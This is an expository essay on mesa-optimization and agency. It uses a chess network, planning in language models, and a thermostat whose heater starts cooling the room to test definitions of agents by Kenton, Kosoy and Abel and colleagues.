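In an optimizer, the best-scoring candidate should determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that it often does not in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They applied the network's final, move-selecting stage to the activations of earlier layers to see what the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate.

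The look-ahead was working in these positions. The third move was still important, and a probe could read it with up to 79% accuracy. The later layers then shifted towards safer play, but most of the winning lines required a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the activations to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The network also estimates who is winning. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. Comparing the two requires running the network again on each new position, so these estimates were not available when it chose. Still, an MPC controller that found the plan that scored best on its objective and then carried out a safer-looking one would be malfunctioning.

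Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training objective caused the error. When they ran the same puzzles through the tree search that generates the training data, it gave the correct move 93% of the weight on average, so the error comes from the network and not from its training target. The most likely explanation is that caution is a good rule in most games and the network applies it too widely.

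Together with the other chess studies, this suggests that the network chooses its move partly by look-ahead and partly by learned habits. The chess network is therefore a weaker case of mesa-optimization than the Sokoban network. Researchers have found that future moves affect its choice, and they have found some sign of competition between lines of play, but they have not found a single objective that decides between those lines.

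### Planned words in language models

Similar methods can detect whether a language model has settled on a word before it writes the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes internal features that represent the planned word and activate other features that work backwards from it. Larger models in the family studied did this more often. But they did not use one general planning mechanism, and the abilities appeared piecemeal, starting with common tasks.

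*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows why probes are not enough. The study tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see whether a probe could read the model's plan and whether patching a particular place in the network changed what the model went on to write. Strong probe results did not guarantee that such a place existed. Whether it did depended on the model's size and architecture.

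If a model chooses a word in advance and that word shapes the words leading up to it, the chosen word is a plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. The model would be searching only if it also held candidate words and chose between them by a score. Even then, its mesa-objective might cover only how to finish a line.

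## Definitions that require adaptation

Live MPC counts as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition even when its model is wrong and the room is cold, because it still searches. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

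The rock example also counts against judging a system only by its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' formula could wrongly classify such a lucky object as an agent. They add that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing it by its goal cannot make the description much shorter. This may be why the formula put the on-off thermostat so close to the line between agent and non-agent.

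### Mechanism variables and the mouse

Kenton and colleagues explain the formal version with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that goes right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and a mouse that goes left finds it with probability 0.30. If the ice changed so that the mouse slid the wrong way 75% of the time, the two numbers would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would go left.

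In an ordinary causal graph, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a mechanism variable, which describes how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the one for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes. Each change lasts for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it.

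An arrow from an outcome's mechanism to the decision rule marks a decision if it meets two conditions:

- The rule still responds to that mechanism when the outcome has no further effects.
- The rule stops responding when the choice itself has no effects.

Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow a terminal edge. The arrow from the cheese qualifies because the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and would have no reason to keep track of it if its choice made no difference. The arrow from the ice does not qualify, because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position did not affect whether it got the cheese. The method therefore labels the choice as the decision and the cheese as the utility, while the position is only a means. The proof that the method finds the right labels assumes that agents always respond optimally and never change their rule without a reason.

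### A heater that cools the room

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. Suppose a command for 4 kW now removes 4 kW of heat from the example room, and a command for 2 kW removes 2 kW. With 0 °C outdoors, no controller could keep this room at 20 °C, so the best response is to leave the heater off and let the room fall to 0 °C.

The on-off thermostat switches the heater on at 19.5 °C, but the room gets colder and never reaches the upper limit, so the heater stays on. The temperature falls below 0 °C after four hours and approaches −40 °C. The PID controller does the same, because its proportional and integral terms increase the heater's power as the temperature falls. The heater fixed at 2 kW cools the room only to −20 °C.

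Most of the adaptive controllers fail too. The MIT rule has the sign of the heater's effect built in, so it moves θ the wrong way. The self-tuning regulator described earlier estimates only R. With the room at −40 °C and the heater at 4 kW, it would calculate an R of −10 °C per kW, which no wall can have, and its proportional term would still set the heater to full power. The multiple-model controller, whose models have R equal to 10, 5 and 3.3, responds to the fault as if it were a draught. After an hour at 2 kW, a room that started at 20 °C is at 16.2 °C. The model with the leakiest walls predicted 16.5 °C, the closest of the three, so the controller selects that model and turns the heater up.

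A self-tuner can pass if it also estimates the heater's effect and its designer has not fixed the sign. Write the hourly rule as T_next = 0.905 T + bQ, where b was 0.952 for the working heater. If the regulator attributes the whole surprise to the heater, the same reading gives

b = (16.2 − 0.905 × 20)/2 = −0.95

Holding 20 °C would then require a heater power of −2 kW, which is impossible, so the regulator switches the heater off. If it were 30 °C outdoors, the regulator would hold 20 °C by running the reversed heater at 1 kW. Nussbaum's rule, which also makes no assumption about the sign, would pass if the device could both heat and cool and were powerful enough.

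Even this self-tuner needs extra rules. If it removes half of its prediction error at each step, its first correction moves b from 0.952 to exactly zero, which makes the heater power undefined because its formula divides by b. The regulator also gets no more evidence about the heater once the heater is off. If someone repaired the wiring the next morning, the room would stay at 0 °C until the regulator turned the heater on again to test it. Dual control includes this kind of probing.

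Live MPC with a fixed model does not meet a definition that requires adaptation, although it plans at every step. When the room is at −40 °C, the controller predicts that an hour at full power will bring it to −32.4 °C. An hour later the room is still at −40 °C, and the controller makes the same prediction. Explicit MPC and its neural-network copy send the same commands without making the prediction.

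However, Kenton and colleagues require a system to adapt only once it is aware of the change, and they note that one can tell a person about it. Someone could similarly change the 0.952 in live MPC's model to −0.952, and the same search would then leave the heater off. Explicit MPC's stored law has no such number to change. Live MPC is therefore an agent if changing the coefficient counts as informing the controller, but not if it counts as redesigning it. Explicit MPC is not an agent in either case.

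The learned thermostat with one switching temperature also fails. Q-learning that continues during operation can pass, depending on the reward. Under the original reward, a room at 0 °C and a room at −40 °C both give zero reward, so the controller has no incentive to leave the heater off. A reward equal to minus the squared error would provide that incentive.

| Controller | Where the room is heading | What happens to the control law |
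|---|---|---|
| Heater fixed at 2 kW | −20 °C | nothing |
| On-off thermostat | −40 °C | nothing |
| PID | −40 °C | the integral term grows, which makes the room colder |
| MIT rule | −40 °C | θ grows, which makes the room colder |
| Multiple models that all assume a working heater | −40 °C | the controller selects the law for a draughty room |
| Self-tuner that can reverse the sign | 0 °C | the response to cold reverses |
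| Live MPC with a fixed model | −40 °C | nothing |
| Live MPC that re-estimates the heater's effect | 0 °C | the new model leads to new plans |
| Explicit MPC, neural copy, learned thermostat | −40 °C | nothing |
| Q-learning during operation, with a suitable reward | 0 °C | the controller learns to leave the heater off |

The order of the series therefore changes. A self-tuner that applies a formula passes, while a controller that compares whole heating plans fails.

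The PID controller is harder to classify when the change is milder. Opening the window halves the warming that each kilowatt eventually produces, so it also changes the effect of the controller's actions. The integral term responds by raising the heater power at 20 °C from 2 to 4 kW, which looks like a change of policy. But the integral term also changed during the overnight power cut, when the controller's commands had no effect. On a strict reading, this rules out a terminal edge, because an agent whose actions made no difference would have no reason to change its rule.

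Keeping the room comfortable also does not prove that a controller has adapted. In *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025) construct a nonlinear system in which a feedback rule works equally well with its sign reversed. The input's effect keeps changing direction as the input grows, so a rule that keeps increasing the input eventually pushes the system the right way. Such a rule keeps working after a reversal without changing, so it would not count as an agent on that evidence.

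### The process that made the controller

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They also conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is in general an agent only in combination with its training. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy no longer changes.

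This seems to move the agency to the designer. When the heater reverses, a person has to notice the cold and swap the wires, with no help from the thermostat. The same reasoning would also apply to a bottle cap, because its maker would have made it wider for a wider bottle. Kenton and colleagues accept much of this, and consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

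Whether the designer gets the label depends on which variables the causal model includes. In another of the paper's examples, someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds it, and its readings are correct or not. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. A model of the heated room that omits the designer could label the thermostat a decision in the same way.

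The verdict on training depends on how detailed the graph is. When the graph of an actor-critic method includes both the actor and the critic, the analysis finds two agents with different utilities. The critic's utility depends on how accurately it predicts the reward, and the actor's depends on how high the critic's estimate is. A coarser graph that leaves out the critic shows a single agent that influences the room to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

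Training processes also differ in how much human help they need. Liebeskind and colleagues' heating policies learned in a simulator, so they could learn about a reversed heater only if someone first changed the simulator. A learner that keeps training in the real building could detect the reversal from how the room responds. The policy and its training process would then adapt without a designer, which makes them together a better candidate for an agent than a thermostat and its manufacturer.

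Such learners recover from reversed actions, though to very different degrees. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports tests of several algorithms in the game Breakout, in which the effects of the actions were suddenly reversed. One algorithm, Disco, averaged 9.8 points before the switch and 8.8 at the end of the test, while the standard algorithms A2C and PPO ended at 5.2 and 5.3. In the simpler game Catch, a deep Q-network (DQN) did much worse than Disco after the reversal when it kept its store of past experience, but better than Disco when the researchers cleared that store at the moment of the switch. The old experience was misleading because it recorded what the actions did before the reversal.

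### Frozen networks that adapt

The claim that frozen policies do not adapt is true of many robots. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen policies on simulated robots under eleven physical changes invisible to the robots' cameras, such as motors that carried out only half of each command. The policies planned much the same movements as before, and their average success rate was only 27.8%.

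The researchers then put an adaptive controller between each policy and the robot. The controller calculates the command that would have produced the observed movement on the original robot, and compares it with the command it sent. For each direction of movement, it evaluates three hypotheses: that the robot is unchanged, that the robot scales and shifts every command, or that the robot's response depends on the situation, as when it picks up a heavy object. If the robot moves half as far as it should, the controller increases the next commands. The controller identified the true scaling within four to six short sequences of actions, and average success rose to 62.9%.

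This is multiple-model adaptive control with a neural network supplying the plan. The policy stayed the same, so only the layer around it adapted. A robot with this layer is therefore a better candidate for an agent than the policy alone. The eleven changes did not include a reversed motor.

A network whose weights are frozen can also adapt without such a layer if it has a memory. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey networks that infer what to do from a record of recent observations, actions and rewards. To test for adaptation, they propose giving a network the same observation with two different records. The network has adapted if its action changes in the way the records imply and the result improves. In the example room, both records would end at 18 °C, but the heater would have been warming the room in the first and cooling the room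 in the second. A policy that adapts would switch the heater on after the first record and leave it off after the second.

In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what amounts to the reversed-heater test for learned policies. In many of their simulated tasks, a hidden switch reverses the effect of every motor command. They call these tasks non-overlapping, because any policy that has no memory and cannot see the switch must do badly in at least one switch position. Their policy summarizes a window of recent movements in eight numbers, which a second network turns into weights for a small part of the policy. Without further training, their policy scored 58.1% higher on held-out tasks than a policy trained on a random mixture of conditions, and 11.5% higher than a policy that was told the hidden conditions.

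So a frozen policy can pass the test if its training prepared it to adapt. But the switch has only two positions, so a policy trained on both only has to recognize which position the switch is in. An engineer could give an on-off thermostat the same ability with one more bit of memory. After 15 minutes at full power, a room that started at 20 °C is at 20.5 °C with a working heater and at 18.5 °C with a reversed one. The thermostat could set the bit according to which change it measures, and reverse its rule when the bit changes.

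Stronger evidence of adaptation would come from changes that training did not include, and the results on these are mixed. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a walking policy that adapted over several seconds when physical conditions varied twice as much as in training. The policy also controlled real robots whose bodies it had not encountered. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, trained networks to balance simulated poles and linked arms with unknown parameters, and the networks also stabilized some systems outside the training range. But the record these networks received covered only how the system moves without control, so they could not infer from it which way a motor pushes.

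*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested a frozen network that predicts the results of actions. Given 256 examples of an unfamiliar combination of rules, the network's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 69.3%. When the unfamiliar rule was a gate that blocked sideways movement, the examples improved overall accuracy but made the network worse at cases where the gate should have stopped an object. In those cases, it often predicted that the object would pass through.

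An agent may also recognize a reversal and still fail to adapt to it. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports tests of language-model agents in games that reversed the meaning of symbols, for example by drawing walls as empty space. With a hint, the agents could often say that the labels might be reversed, but they struggled to turn this into a reliable strategy. When sparse feedback was the only clue, they mostly failed to adapt. This is weak evidence about newer models, and the games reversed what the agents saw rather than what their actions did.

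Run and Ding single out changes in what actions do as especially difficult for networks that rely on a record. If the heater reverses halfway through the day, the record still contains evidence from the morning that heating works, and the network has to stop relying on it. Benad and colleagues usually kept the switch in one position for a whole episode, so their main tests did not require this.

The meaning of "frozen" is also unclear for some of these systems. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) describes a policy whose weights all stay fixed during use, while gradient descent adjusts a separate "belief" vector until the system predicts the results of its own actions. The policy then takes this vector as an input. A self-tuning regulator has the same structure, with a fixed program and a changing estimate. The policy changes during use if the vector counts as part of it, but if the vector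 is only an input, the policy is frozen and so is the control law of every self-tuning regulator. Fixed weights are therefore a poor test of whether a system can adapt.

### Optimization plus learning

In response to Flint's definition, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy argues that leaving out learning would put bacteria, runaway global warming and dangerous AI in one category of "optimization risks", although they need very different solutions.

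Kosoy also objects that Flint does not explain how agents differ from other optimizing systems. Flint uses a tree as his example of an optimizing system that is not an agent, and Kosoy points out that the essay gives no example of an AI system that fits this description.

A controller can sometimes steer a class of worlds without learning. An on-off thermostat works in any room that its heater can keep warm, without identifying which room it is in. Under Benad and colleagues' distinction, rooms with thick and thin walls overlap because the same switching rule works in both. A room with a working heater and a room with a reversed one do not overlap, because any fixed response to cold is wrong in one of them. To succeed in both, a controller must collect evidence while it runs and store the result.

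Learning in this sense can be very simple. The thermostat with the extra bit learns one fact, which its designer had foreseen. A self-tuner that can reverse the sign learns a number from a continuous range. Applying Kosoy's definition to a controller therefore requires first stating a class of worlds. A thermostat could count as an agent for one class and not for another.

### Agency relative to a frame

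Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from four conditions based largely on a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, who treat the last two as one, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- Individuality means that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. For the room, the boundary could enclose only the thermostat, or the thermostat and the heater.
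- Source of action means that the system originates its own actions, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' finding that the result depends on which variables the causal model includes.
- Normativity means that the system has goals. Since every controller maximizes something, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
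- Adaptivity means that the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of its goals. One observer may count any change in output, while another may call a policy fixed if it always gives the same action for the same input.

Zadeh argued in 1963 that the useful question about adaptivity is what a system is adaptive to. By this standard, an on-off thermostat is adaptive to the weather. A self-tuning controller that can reverse the sign of its control action is also adaptive to a faulty heater, but an observer can still describe it as a fixed rule by treating its stored estimate as another input.

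The reversed-heater test measures adaptation to a changed world only if the heater is outside the boundary. In that case, the thermostat's action is a command, and the fault changes what that command does to the world. If the heater is inside the boundary, the action is the heat it supplies or removes. Heat still affects the room as it did before, so the fault is an internal failure.

Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. They argue convincingly that an observer has to choose, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing, because people often have good reasons for them. Someone replacing a thermostat, for example, has reason to draw the boundary around the part they can replace.

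If Abel and colleagues are right, the question "is a thermostat an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies a frame. Controllers can still be compared within a frame. In the next table, the boundary is always around the controller and the goal is always 20 °C, but what counts as adapting varies. The self-tuner in the table is the version that can reverse the sign.

| What has to change | On-off thermostat | PID | Live MPC with a fixed model | Self-tuner |
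|---|---|---|---|---|
| the heater's output, when the room temperature changes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the output at a given temperature, after someone opens the window | no | yes | no | yes |
| the response to cold, after the heater reverses | no | no | no | yes |

An engineer can check every entry with a thermometer and a record of the heater's commands. People who disagree about whether PID control is adaptive may be using standards from different rows. The on-off thermostat and live MPC have the same answers in all three rows, so adding search without updating the model does not make a controller more adaptive under any of these standards.
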